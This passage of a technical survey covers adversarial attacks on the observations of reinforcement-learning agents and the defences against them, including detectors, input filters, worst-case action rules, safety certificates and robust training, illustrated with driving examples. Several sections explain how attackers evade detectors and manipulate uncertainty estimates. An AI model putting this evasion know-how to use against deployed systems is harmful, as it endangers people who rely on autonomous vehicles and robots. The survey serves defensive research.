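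Pintor and colleagues also measured crashes with one of the best detectors, set to a threshold that gave false alarms on 10% of normal observations. The detector greatly reduced crashes, but the test ended each drive at the first alarm and assumed that the car had stopped safely in an emergency lane. If false alarms were independent from step to step, about 99% of normal drives that lasted the maximum 40 steps would contain at least one. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms, and the near-perfect AUC suggests that it could still detect attacks, at least those with large perturbations. The attackers did not know about the detector, so the experiment did not test the fourth premise.

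Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, did test that premise, on agents playing Atari games. Their detector measures how sharply the policy's output curves around an observation. Let J(s) be −log π(a | s), where a is the agent's preferred action in s, so that J is small when the preference is strong. The detector takes a small step η in a direction given by the gradient of J and computes

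c = J(s + η) − [J(s) + ∇J(s) · η].

The bracketed term is the value J would have after the step if J changed linearly. The difference c therefore measures curvature, and computing it takes only one gradient and two evaluations of the policy.

The value of c is usually negative for ordinary observations and larger for attacked ones. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen attribute this to how attackers find perturbations. An attacker searches near the true observation for a point that scores best on some objective, such as making the agent strongly prefer a wrong action while changing the image only slightly. Moving in any direction from that point worsens the score, so the surface cannot curve sharply downward there. Ordinary observations do not come from such a search. The detector records the mean and spread of c in normal play and flags any observation whose c is too far from the mean.

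At a false alarm rate of 1%, the curvature detector caught at least 99% of one-step gradient perturbations in all seven games. It caught 71% to 99% of perturbations from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that works, depending on the game. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen then attacked the detector as well as the policy, allowing the attack to lose at most 10% of its effect. The detection rate fell to between 38% and 85%. An older detector, designed for image classifiers, caught less than 2% of perturbations from a different detector-aware attack, while the curvature detector caught at least 86%.

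A detection rate of 38% still leaves an attacker at some risk. If detections were independent, an attack with three altered observations would go undetected only 24% of the time. But an alarm on the last of the three might come too late. At ten observations per second, a 1% false alarm rate would also produce a false alarm every ten seconds on average. And because the detector checks each observation separately, it can't flag a false scene that is identical to an ordinary one.

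### Averaging three filters

A defence can also try to repair the observation. In *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (July 2025), Mohan, Rößle and colleagues passed each observation through three filters. One adds a little random noise, which can break up a carefully tuned perturbation. Another is an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct normal observations. The third is principal component analysis, which keeps only the main directions in which normal observations vary. The driving agent receives the average of the three results and needs no retraining.

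Mohan and colleagues attacked an agent that learns Q-values with the fast gradient sign method and ran 100 drives per condition.

| Task | Collision rate without attack | Under attack | With one filter | With all three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motorway | 3% | 50% | 24% to 26% | 9% |
| Merging | 1% | 69% | 39% | 2% |

On the motorway, average reward recovered from 5.9 to 18.4, compared with 30.6 without an attack. The combined filter did much better than any single filter, perhaps because the filters' errors partly cancelled out.

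The paper calls this system an ensemble, but the system does not estimate uncertainty. It has only one driving network and combines three filtered versions of that network's input. A large difference between the versions might be a useful warning, but the system averages them, so the car never becomes more cautious.

The experiment used a weak attack that takes a single step using the gradient of the policy alone, without accounting for the filters. In the *ARB4WM* benchmark, simple filters were less effective when the attacker took them into account, and the same could happen here. The published tables also omit how the filtered agent drives when it is not under attack. This matters because in *RoAd-RL*, a later benchmark by some of the same researchers, certain filters did more damage than the attacks.

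### Attacks on the estimate itself

Most of the results above come from tests in which nobody tried to manipulate the uncertainty estimate. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) reports an experiment with such an attack on an image classifier. The attack lowered the classifier's confidence in its correct answers and raised its confidence in its wrong ones, without changing any of the answers.

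The experiments used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. One network, EfficientNet, classified 77.7% of the images correctly both before and after the attack. But with full access to the network and ε = 0.005, which is little more than one brightness level per pixel, the attack made the confidence ranking worse than random. Almost all of the 20% of answers with the highest confidence were wrong.

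The table shows the damage done by an attacker who could only query the target network and computed the perturbations on other networks. Galil and El-Yaniv measure this damage by sorting the predictions by confidence, keeping only the most confident ones, and averaging the error rate over every possible cut-off.

| Network and confidence signal | No attack | Attack with ε = 0.005 |
| --- | --- | --- |
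| One ResNet50, class probability | 7.0% | 43.7% |
| Five ResNet50s, attack computed on similar networks | 6.4% | 27.9% |
| Five ResNet50s, attack computed on different networks | 6.4% | 18.2% |
| One MobileNetV2, class probability | 9.0% | 23.7% |
| One MobileNetV2, 30 dropout passes | 9.5% | 21.3% |

Ensembles withstood the attack better than a single network, and larger ensembles did better than smaller ones. Dropout helped only a little. The attack changed every method's ranking.

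A driving agent with the same weakness would call for help on a clear road and keep control when it was about to make a mistake. The attack does not cause the mistake, because it does not change the network's answers. The attacker also has to know which answers are wrong. This can be hard to find out for photographs, but the attacker in the SA-MDP model reads the true state at every step and would often know.

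To draw an agent into danger, an attacker usually has to change its action while keeping uncertainty low. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) describes two attacks of this kind on image classifiers. In the first, from 2017, Carlini and Wagner defeated a detector based on dropout variance 98% of the time, although they needed notably large perturbations. The detector had previously caught 96% of attacked CIFAR-10 images with 1% false alarms. The second, later attack aims for more than 95% confidence in a wrong answer while keeping uncertainty no higher than it was for the original image. In a control agent, that result would meet the third condition of the working definition of overconfidence almost exactly.

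Their own experiments separate the two goals. An overconfidence attack lowers the uncertainty estimate whether or not the answer is correct, and an underconfidence attack raises it. They concentrated on overconfidence attacks and tested them on classifiers and semantic segmentation networks, which assign a class such as "road" or "car" to every pixel. Attacks that aimed only at the estimate changed it more effectively than attacks that also had to produce a wrong answer. Segmentation is a common step in driving systems, so this result is more relevant to driving than those on single photographs, but the networks did not choose actions.

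### Estimates that are harder to manipulate

The size of the perturbations in the 2017 attack is one reason not to dismiss uncertainty estimates. Ledda and colleagues explain that when an attacker pushes an image towards a wrong class, the variance first rises, because some dropout passes have switched to that class and others have not. It falls again only after a clear majority have switched. An attacker limited to small perturbations may therefore produce a wrong answer while the variance is still high.

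The two-input car from the earlier sections behaves similarly, since the smaller attack left its policy with almost no preference between braking and keeping its speed. If the physics of a sensor limits an attacker to small errors, a threshold on uncertainty could still detect many attacks. However, this explanation depends on the policy switching between discrete actions. A policy that outputs a continuous acceleration has no such switch, and a slightly wrong acceleration over several steps can cause a crash.

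Prior networks can increase the computation needed to find a successful attack, but they do not rule one out. A prior network outputs a distribution over possible class probabilities in a single pass, much as the safety network in *SEVI* outputs a distribution over possible risks. Malinin and Gales reported in 2019 that, on two datasets of small photographs, attacks that both changed the answer and evaded detection took more computation against their prior networks than against networks with dropout or standard adversarial training.

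Adversarial training may also help. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, studied the range of entropy values an attacker can produce for a given image within the perturbation budget. They argue from theory that training against ordinary attacks narrows this range, and confirm this with publicly available robust networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Networks trained this way are less confident in general, and an attacker can change their confidence less in either direction.

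Galil and El-Yaniv had reached a less favourable conclusion, finding no significant robustness when they tried their attack on an adversarially trained network. The two results may be compatible, because the studies measured different things. As an invented example, suppose a standard network has an entropy of 0.2 for a correct answer and 1.4 for a wrong one, and an attacker can shift each by 0.7. The attacker can then reverse their order by moving them to 0.9 and 0.7. Suppose that after adversarial training the entropies are 1.1 and 1.4, and the attacker can shift each by only 0.2. The attacker can still reverse the order by moving them to 1.3 and 1.2. The range of each value is much narrower, but a threshold between the two would still fail. The example shows only that a narrow range does not guarantee a reliable ranking.

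The 2024 result also concerns entropy, whereas the robots described above rely mainly on epistemic uncertainty. Ledda and colleagues note that it is hard to find adversarially trained networks that also give sound estimates of epistemic uncertainty.

All the direct attacks on uncertainty estimates in this section come from work on images, where each decision stands alone. For agents that act over time, the nearest evidence comes from attacks on detectors, and it is mixed. Evading the curvature detector in Atari games weakened the attack somewhat. Evading the detector of a robot's world model removed most of the measured damage, but on CartPole the relaxed illusory attack escaped detection without losing any strength. The fourth premise therefore holds to different degrees in different tasks, and a designer would have to test it with an attacker who knows how the agent estimates its uncertainty.

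### Reaction time and a safe fallback

Even if no attacker could lower the uncertainty estimate, it would still need to rise in time to prevent a crash. The car in the earlier braking example covers its margin in 0.08 seconds. If it chooses an action every 0.1 seconds, an alarm that comes one step after the last moment for braking cannot prevent the crash. An alarm that hands control to a person needs a much larger margin, because the person has to understand the scene before acting.

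Caution works better when it means slowing down early. Suppose the same car has slowed from 15 to 10 metres per second because its networks disagreed further back. It then needs 6.6 metres to stop. If an attacker adds 4 metres to the distance reading and the car brakes at a true distance of 12 metres, it stops 5.4 metres short of the obstacle. At 15 metres per second, the same false reading led to a collision at 6.5 metres per second. This is the strongest argument for a cost function like that of Kahn and colleagues, which reduces speed before anything has gone wrong. It still depends on a high uncertainty estimate during the approach, and the networks have no reason to disagree if an attacker shows them an ordinary road from the start.

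The response also has to be safe. Braking suits a car approaching a stopped lorry but may be the wrong choice in fast traffic, as Lütjens and colleagues recognised. Pintor and colleagues assumed that an emergency lane would be available. Shithil and Liu trained a recovery policy for their robot arm, but they needed 200 human demonstrations for one task in a fixed workspace, and driving involves far more situations to recover from.

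A fallback also gives the attacker a new target. In an underconfidence attack, as Ledda and colleagues defined it in 2023, the attacker raises the uncertainty estimate until the people or systems that depend on the output can no longer use it. If high uncertainty makes a car brake, the attacker can choose when it brakes, including when another vehicle is close behind. The designer can raise the braking threshold to prevent this, but the car will then ignore more justified warnings.

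## Defences that act on the worst case

An agent doesn't have to detect a false observation if it always allows for one. If the designer knows that no reading can be wrong by more than ε, the agent can choose an action that would be acceptable in every true state within ε of what it observes. This protects the agent even when a false scene looks ordinary, as long as the true state is within ε of that scene. If the attacker removes a lorry from view, the true state is usually outside that range and the agent has no protection. The agent also makes the same allowance when nobody is attacking, which reduces its performance.

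### Subtracting the error from every reading

The car in the earlier example brakes when the obstacle appears to be 16 metres away. Suppose its designer expects errors of up to 4 metres and makes the car subtract 4 metres from every reading.

| Attacker's error | Original car | Car that subtracts 4 m |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −4 m | stops 5.2 m short | stops 9.2 m short |
| none | stops 1.2 m short | stops 5.2 m short |
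| +4 m | hits at 6.5 m/s | stops 1.2 m short |
| +6 m | hits at 8.5 m/s | hits at 3.5 m/s |

Under the attack that caused the crash, the car now stops where the original car stops on true readings. Without an attack, it stops 5.2 metres short. An attacker who understates the distance can make it stop 9.2 metres short, because the car subtracts 4 metres from a reading that is already 4 metres too low. The protection depends on the designer's estimate of ε, and a reading error of 6 metres still causes a collision, although a slower one.

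### Lower bounds on a network's values

A learned policy that takes in dozens of numbers has no single reading to correct. In 2019, the researchers who had built the pedestrian-avoiding vehicle with dropout networks proposed a more general rule. Lütjens, Everett and How (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, start from an agent that has already learned Q-values and change only how it picks its action:

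a* = argmax over a of min over s in B(o) of Q(s, a).

Here o is the observation and B(o) is the set of all states within ε of o. In worst-case action selection, the agent finds each action's lowest value over the states in B(o), then takes the action whose lowest value is highest. Suppose a car observes a lorry 20 metres ahead and ε is 4 metres.

| Action | Value at 16 m | Value at 20 m | Value at 24 m | Lowest |
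| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep speed | −40 | 6 | 7 | −40 |
| Brake | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

An ordinary agent compares the values at 20 metres and keeps its speed. The worst-case rule compares −40 with 1 and brakes.

Finding the exact minimum for a neural network takes too long for most robots, so Lütjens and colleagues compute a guaranteed lower bound instead. They adapted a method from image classification that passes ranges through the network in place of single numbers. Each input starts with the range o ± ε, from which the method calculates the range of values that can reach each unit in the next layer. A typical unit outputs its input z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. When the range of z is entirely positive or entirely negative, the unit behaves like a straight line and the method represents it exactly. When the range includes zero, the method encloses the unit's output between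 two parallel lines. For z between −1 and 3, these are 0.75z and 0.75(z + 1).

After this replacement, the value of each action is never below some linear function c · s + d, and the minimum of a linear function over the ball is simple:

c · o + d − Σᵢ εᵢ|cᵢ|.

The attacker of the two-input car made the same calculation. Each input i has its own error limit εᵢ, so the designer can allow for errors in a pedestrian's position while treating the agent's own speed as accurate.

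The lines fit worse as the ranges widen. A later paper, *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020), plots one case with a large ε in which the lowest value found for an action was 0.30 and the computed bound was 0.16. The looser bounds hardly matter for small ε, since a slower method with tighter bounds chose the same action in over 99% of steps when ε was below 0.1.

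Everett and colleagues also derive a certificate for each decision, meaning a proven limit that holds for every permitted attack. The agent's action can fall short of the best action for the true state by at most

(highest upper bound of any action) − (lower bound of the chosen action).

In the lorry example, the limit on the loss is 7 − 1 = 6. The actual loss is 0 if the lorry is at 16 metres, 4 if it is at 20 and 6 if it is at 24. The agent can compute the limit without knowing the true state.

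### Avoiding a pedestrian

In the main experiment, a simulated vehicle moves at a constant 1 metre per second and chooses among 11 headings. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and −0.25 for hitting a pedestrian, who walks straight ahead without giving way. The attacker shifts the pedestrian's observed position by up to 0.23 metres, in the direction that makes the vehicle's worst heading look best. The vehicle and pedestrian each have a radius of about half a metre, so a shift of that size can turn a near miss into a collision.

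Collisions fell steadily as the vehicle allowed for larger errors, at every attack strength and under random noise. Average reward rose until the allowance reached about 0.1 metres and dropped sharply beyond about 0.2. The best allowance closely followed the size of the attack. At an allowance of 2 metres, the vehicle turned away from the pedestrian and never reached its goal, even when its observations were accurate.

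The agent retreats partly because running away earns a reward of 0, while a collision earns −0.25. Lütjens and colleagues also point to the "freezing robot problem", in which every way forward could lead to a collision in some permitted state, so the robot stops or flees.

The same worst-case rule helped in two games. On CartPole, an attack cut the score from 200 to 105, and the rule restored the full 200. In Pong, the attacker made the ball appear as many as seven pixels too low. The defended agent considered every height from which the attacker could have moved the ball, and did best when the largest shift it allowed for matched the attacker's. The defence used the fact that the attacker only moved the ball downwards, which a real defender might not know.

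In the pedestrian and CartPole tests, the attack was designed for the ordinary agent and assumed that agent would take the action with the highest value. An adaptive attacker would look for the observation that makes the worst-case rule choose badly. The certificate also applies to adaptive attacks, but the collision rates come only from attacks designed for the ordinary agent.

### When the learned values are wrong

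A larger gap in the certificate is that it bounds the network's output, which Everett and colleagues assume is the true optimal value. If the trained network gave a value of 5 to keeping speed at 16 metres, where the right value is −40, the lower bound for keeping speed would be 5. That bound would be mathematically correct, but the car would drive on and crash.

A large ε makes this more likely, because the ball then contains states unlike any in the training data. Everett and colleagues give this as one reason for the vehicle's retreat. Cautious actions can also take the vehicle into unfamiliar states, where its value estimates are less reliable.

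Even with perfect values, the rule would protect against the current false observation but underestimate the harm from a long attack. This is because Q, as in the maximum-reward attack, is calculated as if all observations from the next step onward were true.

### Narrowing the possibilities with history

Taking the worst case over the whole ball ignores what the agent already knows. In *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Sun and Zheng, 2024), the agent keeps a belief, the set of true states consistent with all its observations and actions so far. After each action, it works out every state that could follow from a state in the set. When the next observation arrives, it discards the states that are more than ε away from that observation. It then takes the worst case over only the remaining states.

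This helps more when the error changes between readings than when it stays the same. Suppose the braking car moves 1.5 metres per step towards a stationary obstacle and ε is 4 metres. A reading of 50 metres allows true distances from 46 to 54, which become 44.5 to 52.5 after one step. If the next reading is 48.5, it allows exactly the same range, so it rules nothing out. This happens whether both readings are true or both contain the same error. Now suppose the true distances are 50 and then 48.5, and the attacker switches the error from +4 to −4. The readings are 54 and 44.5, and the only current distance consistent with both is 48.5.

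In Sun and Zheng's continuous gridworld, an agent has to find gold and avoid a bomb. With ε = 0.5, a gradient attack lowered an ordinary agent's average reward from 157 to −53. The agent with beliefs and the worst-case rule earned 163 without an attack and 176 with it. When the researchers removed one part of the method at a time, an agent with the worst-case rule but no belief earned −71, and one that used a single estimated state without the worst-case rule earned 46. Neither came close to the combination, although each figure averages only ten episodes and the spreads were large.

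For Atari games, a diffusion model replaces the history. It turns each attacked image into several plausible clean ones, and the agent acts on the worst of these. In Pong, this agent scored 19.3 out of 21 under a strong attack with ε = 15/255. The diffusion model alone scored 18.8 and the worst-case rule alone scored −21, so removing the perturbation accounted for nearly all of the agent's success. The diffusion model would have much less to remove if an attacker displayed a plausible but false image.

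Sun and Zheng also bound the loss from pessimism. As the number of training rounds grows, the values fall short of the optimal unattacked ones by at most

(1 + γ)/(1 − γ)² × Δ, where Δ = 2εγ(l_r + l_p|S|R_max/(1 − γ)).

Here l_r and l_p measure how quickly rewards and transition probabilities change from one state to the next, |S| is the number of states, and R_max is the largest reward. The bound shrinks to zero as ε does, but it is far too loose to use. Even with l_p = 0, the bound is 394 when γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and l_r = 1, while an agent that earns between 0 and 1 per step cannot lose more than 100.

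### Pessimism in learning or in acting

The belief-based agent assumes the worst case both when it acts and when it learns. Its training targets use the worst-case value of the next state, where ordinary Q-learning uses the value of the true next state. In November 2026, Venkatesh and colleagues separated the effects of acting and learning this way. They trained one set of values with worst-case targets and another with ordinary targets, collecting the data for both under attack, with the agent choosing actions by the worst-case rule. They then tested each set with and without that rule.

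The table gives mean returns on the five-by-five grid over 500 training runs. The last column uses each run's lowest return across 21 trained attackers and the case without an attacker. Six of the attackers could see the agent's belief.

| Learning | Acting | No attack | Lowest of 22 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard Q-learning | Highest value | 7 | −969 |
| Ordinary targets, data under attack | Highest value | 7 | −950 |
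| Ordinary targets, data under attack | Worst case | −732 | −848 |
| Pessimistic targets | Highest value | −15 | −976 |
| Pessimistic targets | Worst case | −687 | −744 |

Most of the robustness came from acting on the worst case. This beat acting on the highest value in 90% of runs with pessimistic values and in 76% with ordinary values. Learning on the worst case added a smaller benefit, and only for agents that also acted on the worst case. For those agents, pessimistic values beat ordinary ones in 65% of runs. Training on attacked data without pessimism barely helped.

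The pattern was clearer on a continuous version of the grid. When an attacker searched for the most harmful observation, agents that acted on the highest value averaged −15 and −17 with the two sets of values, while agents that acted on the worst case averaged 1 and 2. Pessimistic learning added no measurable benefit, though this comparison covers only five training runs. On CartPole, the researchers applied the worst-case rule to an ordinary network without retraining it, and its score stayed at 500 under an attack that had cut it to 300 without the rule.

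A designer can therefore add much of this protection to an existing agent, but can't get it by training the agent pessimistically and then deploying the faster rule. Each decision took 2.3 to 34 times as long, depending on the task, although the slowest took about a millisecond. On the two continuous tasks, computing the belief also relied on exact knowledge of the physics. On CartPole with ε = 0.10, twice the main budget, the average score under the worst attack fell to 140.

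The grid agents that acted on the worst case performed very poorly when nobody was attacking. In 268 of the 500 runs with fully pessimistic agents, the return was lower in the test without an attacker than in any other test. About 70% of these unattacked episodes ran to the limit of 1,000 moves, losing 1 point per move, because the agent would not commit to a path that might pass the bomb. The agent's belief included 3.6 possible cells on average without an attacker and 2.5 under attack. As with the braking car, unfalsified observations narrowed the possibilities less than an attacker's changing errors did.

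As with the undefended agents, these returns mostly reflect wasted moves rather than visits to the bomb, but a robot that wanders endlessly still fails at its task. Venkatesh and colleagues attribute the loss to how large the error is relative to the map, since one cell is a fifth of the grid's width. They suggest using the worst-case rule only when the belief is large or the best two actions are close in value, but have not tested this.

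### Training the policy to resist

Other methods keep the same acting rule but train a policy whose actions barely change when observations are falsified. They add no computation at each decision. Liu et al. and Wei et al. trained their agents under attack, as described earlier. Three related approaches are common on simulated robots.

The best-known form of smoothness regularisation is SA-Reg, the state-adversarial regularisation that Liu and colleagues compared with adversarial training. It uses the training loss

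loss = ordinary loss + λ max over s̃ in B(s) of D(π(· | s), π(· | s̃)),

where D measures the difference between two sets of action probabilities. The weight λ sets how much performance the designer will give up for stability.

Some defences train the policy and a learned adversary alternately, as in Wei and colleagues' driving study. This can prepare the policy for attacks that build up over many steps, but the adversary needs its own training data, and the policy may adapt too closely to that one adversary.

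Set-based training passes all the permitted observations through the network at once, using ranges as in the pedestrian experiment, and trains on the worst outputs in the resulting range, so it needs no attacker. One such method, Radial, assumes the lowest possible probability for every action that is better than average and the highest for every action that is worse. The range covers every permitted attack, but it is wider than necessary, so the policy may also train against combinations of outputs that no single false observation could produce.

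Two papers from September 2026 compare these approaches. In Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, the researchers prove that smoothness limits the gap between a policy's normal and worst-case return:

J(π) − J(π_wc) ≤ 2R_max/(1 − γ)² × (average shift in action probabilities).

With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, the factor is 20,000, so a shift of 0.01 gives a useless limit of 200. The form of the bounds is more informative than their size. The corresponding bound for Radial contains Radial's training loss plus the smoothness penalty, which suggests that Radial and the penalty should work better together.

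The same paper also adjusts the weight λ during training instead of keeping it fixed. The designer sets the largest acceptable gap as a share of normal return, for example 20%. Training raises λ while the estimated gap exceeds this limit and lowers it otherwise. Safe learning methods adjust their penalty for cost in the same way.

The other paper, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, introduces a method called Advis that estimates the worst-case return from ordinary unattacked episodes. It gives each episode the weight

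Πₜ π_wc(aₜ | sₜ)/π(aₜ | sₜ),

which is how much more or less likely the recorded actions would be under attack. Episodes that an attack would make common count for more. No adversary or extra network is necessary, but the weights are unstable over long episodes. If an attack lowers the probability of each recorded action from 0.5 to 0.4, the weight is 0.11 after 10 steps and about 2 in 10 billion after 100. Advis therefore uses short stretches of each episode and raises ε gradually.

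Both papers used the same robots, network size, training length and 2,328 trained attackers per agent, so the next table combines their results. Each cell gives the return without an attack, followed by the lowest return under any of the three types of attack.

| Training method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smoothness (SA-Reg) | 4,903 → 3,796 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 6,129 → 401 |
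| Set-based (Radial) | 4,054 → 4,028 | 3,487 → 859 | 3,114 → 543 |
| Radial with smoothness | 5,272 → 4,614 | 2,877 → 1,054 | 4,588 → 3,977 |
| Learned adversary (SA-ATLA) | 5,401 → 343 | 3,261 → 869 | 6,132 → 222 |
| Learned adversary (PA-ATLA) | 4,294 → 1,934 | 3,106 → 615 | 5,781 → 1,624 |
| Advis | 4,781 → 4,111 | 2,600 → 1,569 | 4,627 → 2,155 |
| Smoothness, adjusted λ | 4,983 → 4,802 | 2,276 → 1,074 | 5,763 → 3,866 |
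| Radial with smoothness, adjusted λ | 5,903 → 3,728 | 2,617 → 1,487 | 5,585 → 4,644 |

A different method performs best on each robot. Adding smoothness to Radial improved its worst result every time, as the theory suggests. Advis was the best method in its own paper, which tested each approach separately, but the combinations in the other paper did better than Advis on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. The learned-adversary methods did poorly, perhaps partly because they had the same number of training steps as the others. Earlier studies often combined them with a smoothness penalty, which this comparison left out.

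The tolerance on the gap did not work as a guarantee. The Hopper agent trained with Radial and an adjusted λ had a tolerance of 20%, yet the strongest attack cut its return by 43%. The two percentages are not exactly comparable because the constraint applies to discounted return. However, training also drops some terms of the bound and estimates others from samples, so it does not strictly enforce the tolerance. The researchers selected the reported agents by their performance under these same attacks, so a new attacker might lower the returns further.

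The number of attackers matters because each defence has its own weak points. Andam and colleagues ran 432 versions of one attack against six defended agents and found that the most harmful 5% differed greatly from agent to agent. Earlier studies used between 30 and about 200 attackers per agent, which could easily miss the few that work. The agent with the best average could also fail completely against some attackers, so Andam and colleagues recommend reporting the minimum or the average of the worst few per cent.

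None of these tests recorded safety violations, so the returns do not show how often a robot fell.

### Certificates for safety and for risk

Attack tests can show only that a defence has withstood the attacks tried so far. The certificate for worst-case action selection covers every permitted attack, but only for a single decision and in terms of learned values. In *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2022) instead certify that the agent will not enter an unsafe state. They argue that because attacks are rare, it matters much more that a car under attack avoids a crash than that it arrives on time.

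The agent has a perception network, which estimates the true state from an image, and a policy, which chooses an action from that estimate. For a given attack size ε, the certification method first computes a range that contains every estimate the attacker could cause. It then finds every action the policy might take for an estimate in that range, simulates the result of each action, and repeats the process from the new states. If no simulated path reaches an unsafe state within the chosen number of steps, the agent is safe against every attack of size ε. The method tries a list of sizes and returns one that is provably no larger than the true limit of what the agent can withstand.

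The guarantee requires a known starting state, a world without randomness, and a simulator that can predict the result of any action from any state. Traffic meets none of these conditions exactly. The tree can also grow quickly. If the attacker can choose between two actions at every step, 10 steps produce about a thousand branches and 20 steps about a million. The method is therefore most practical when the attacker can rarely change the policy's action.

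A September 2026 certificate covers return instead. In Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, the quantity with a guaranteed minimum is

(1/β) log E[exp(βR)], with β < 0,

where R is the total discounted reward. A negative β gives extra weight to bad outcomes. Suppose an agent earns 100 on nine drives in ten and 0 on the tenth, when it crashes. Its average is 90, but with β = −0.05 its score is only 45. A slow agent that always earns 60 scores 60 and comes out ahead.

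The guarantee applies only to a smoothed policy, which adds random Gaussian noise to every observation before acting. This blurs the difference between a true observation and a slightly false one, and so limits what an attacker can achieve. The budget also differs from the ε-ball, because it covers the whole episode:

(Σₜ ‖δₜ‖ᵖ)^(1/p) ≤ ε,

where δₜ is the perturbation at step t and p is at least 1 but finite. With p = 2 and a budget of 4 metres, the attacker can add 4 metres to one distance reading or 0.4 metres to each of 100. Adding 4 metres to all 100 readings would take a budget of 40. A certificate for a small total budget therefore does not cover the steady error in the braking example.

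Li and colleagues found that agents trained to avoid risk generally had higher guaranteed scores than ordinary agents, especially for large budgets. Too much risk aversion in training lowered the guarantee because the policies became overly conservative. A high score does not rule out an occasional crash unless the designer makes the penalty for crashing large enough.

### Minimising regret instead

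The retreating vehicle and the wandering grid agents support the common objection that worst-case methods are too cautious to be useful. An agent following the worst-case rule considers only how badly an action could turn out and ignores what it gives up by choosing that action. One reply is to minimise regret, which is how much lower an action's value is than that of the best action in the same state. The agent takes the action whose largest possible regret is smallest.

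In the following invented example, the vehicle cannot tell whether a pedestrian is near or far.

| Action | Value if near | Value if far | Lowest value | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go straight | −0.25 | 0.90 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Pass at a distance | −0.05 | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.10 |
| Turn away | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |

Under the worst-case rule, the vehicle turns away, because that action has the highest minimum value, 0. Under minimax regret, it passes at a distance, which loses little compared with the best action in either case.

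Minimising the largest regret can also lead to a dangerous action. If the vehicle has no room to pass the pedestrian at a distance, going straight has a largest regret of 0.25 and turning away has 0.90, so the vehicle goes straight and may hit the pedestrian. It would turn away if the collision penalty were 2 instead of 0.25. A designer who uses regret therefore has to set the penalty carefully or keep a separate limit on safety cost, whereas the worst-case rule avoids the collision with either penalty.

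Counterfactual-error methods apply a similar idea to whole episodes. They train the agent to reduce the difference between its return under attack and the return it would have had without one. The method that Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham published in 2025 uses one extra network to estimate this difference and another to predict the rewards of nearby states. Andam and colleagues tried to include it in their importance-sampling study, but it did not converge within the 2 million training steps they allowed every method. A longer run might have succeeded, so the result suggests that the method is slow to train but doesn't show how robust a finished agent would be.

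For a more direct comparison, they trained some versions of their own method, Advis, to maximise the worst-case return and others to minimise the gap between normal and worst-case return. Neither goal was consistently better across the three robots. A small gap can also result from poor performance, since an agent that always earns nothing has no gap. On HalfCheetah, Radial lost only 26 points under the strongest attack, but its normal return was the lowest of all the methods. Minimising the gap is therefore a useful training goal only if the agent must also perform well when it is not under attack.
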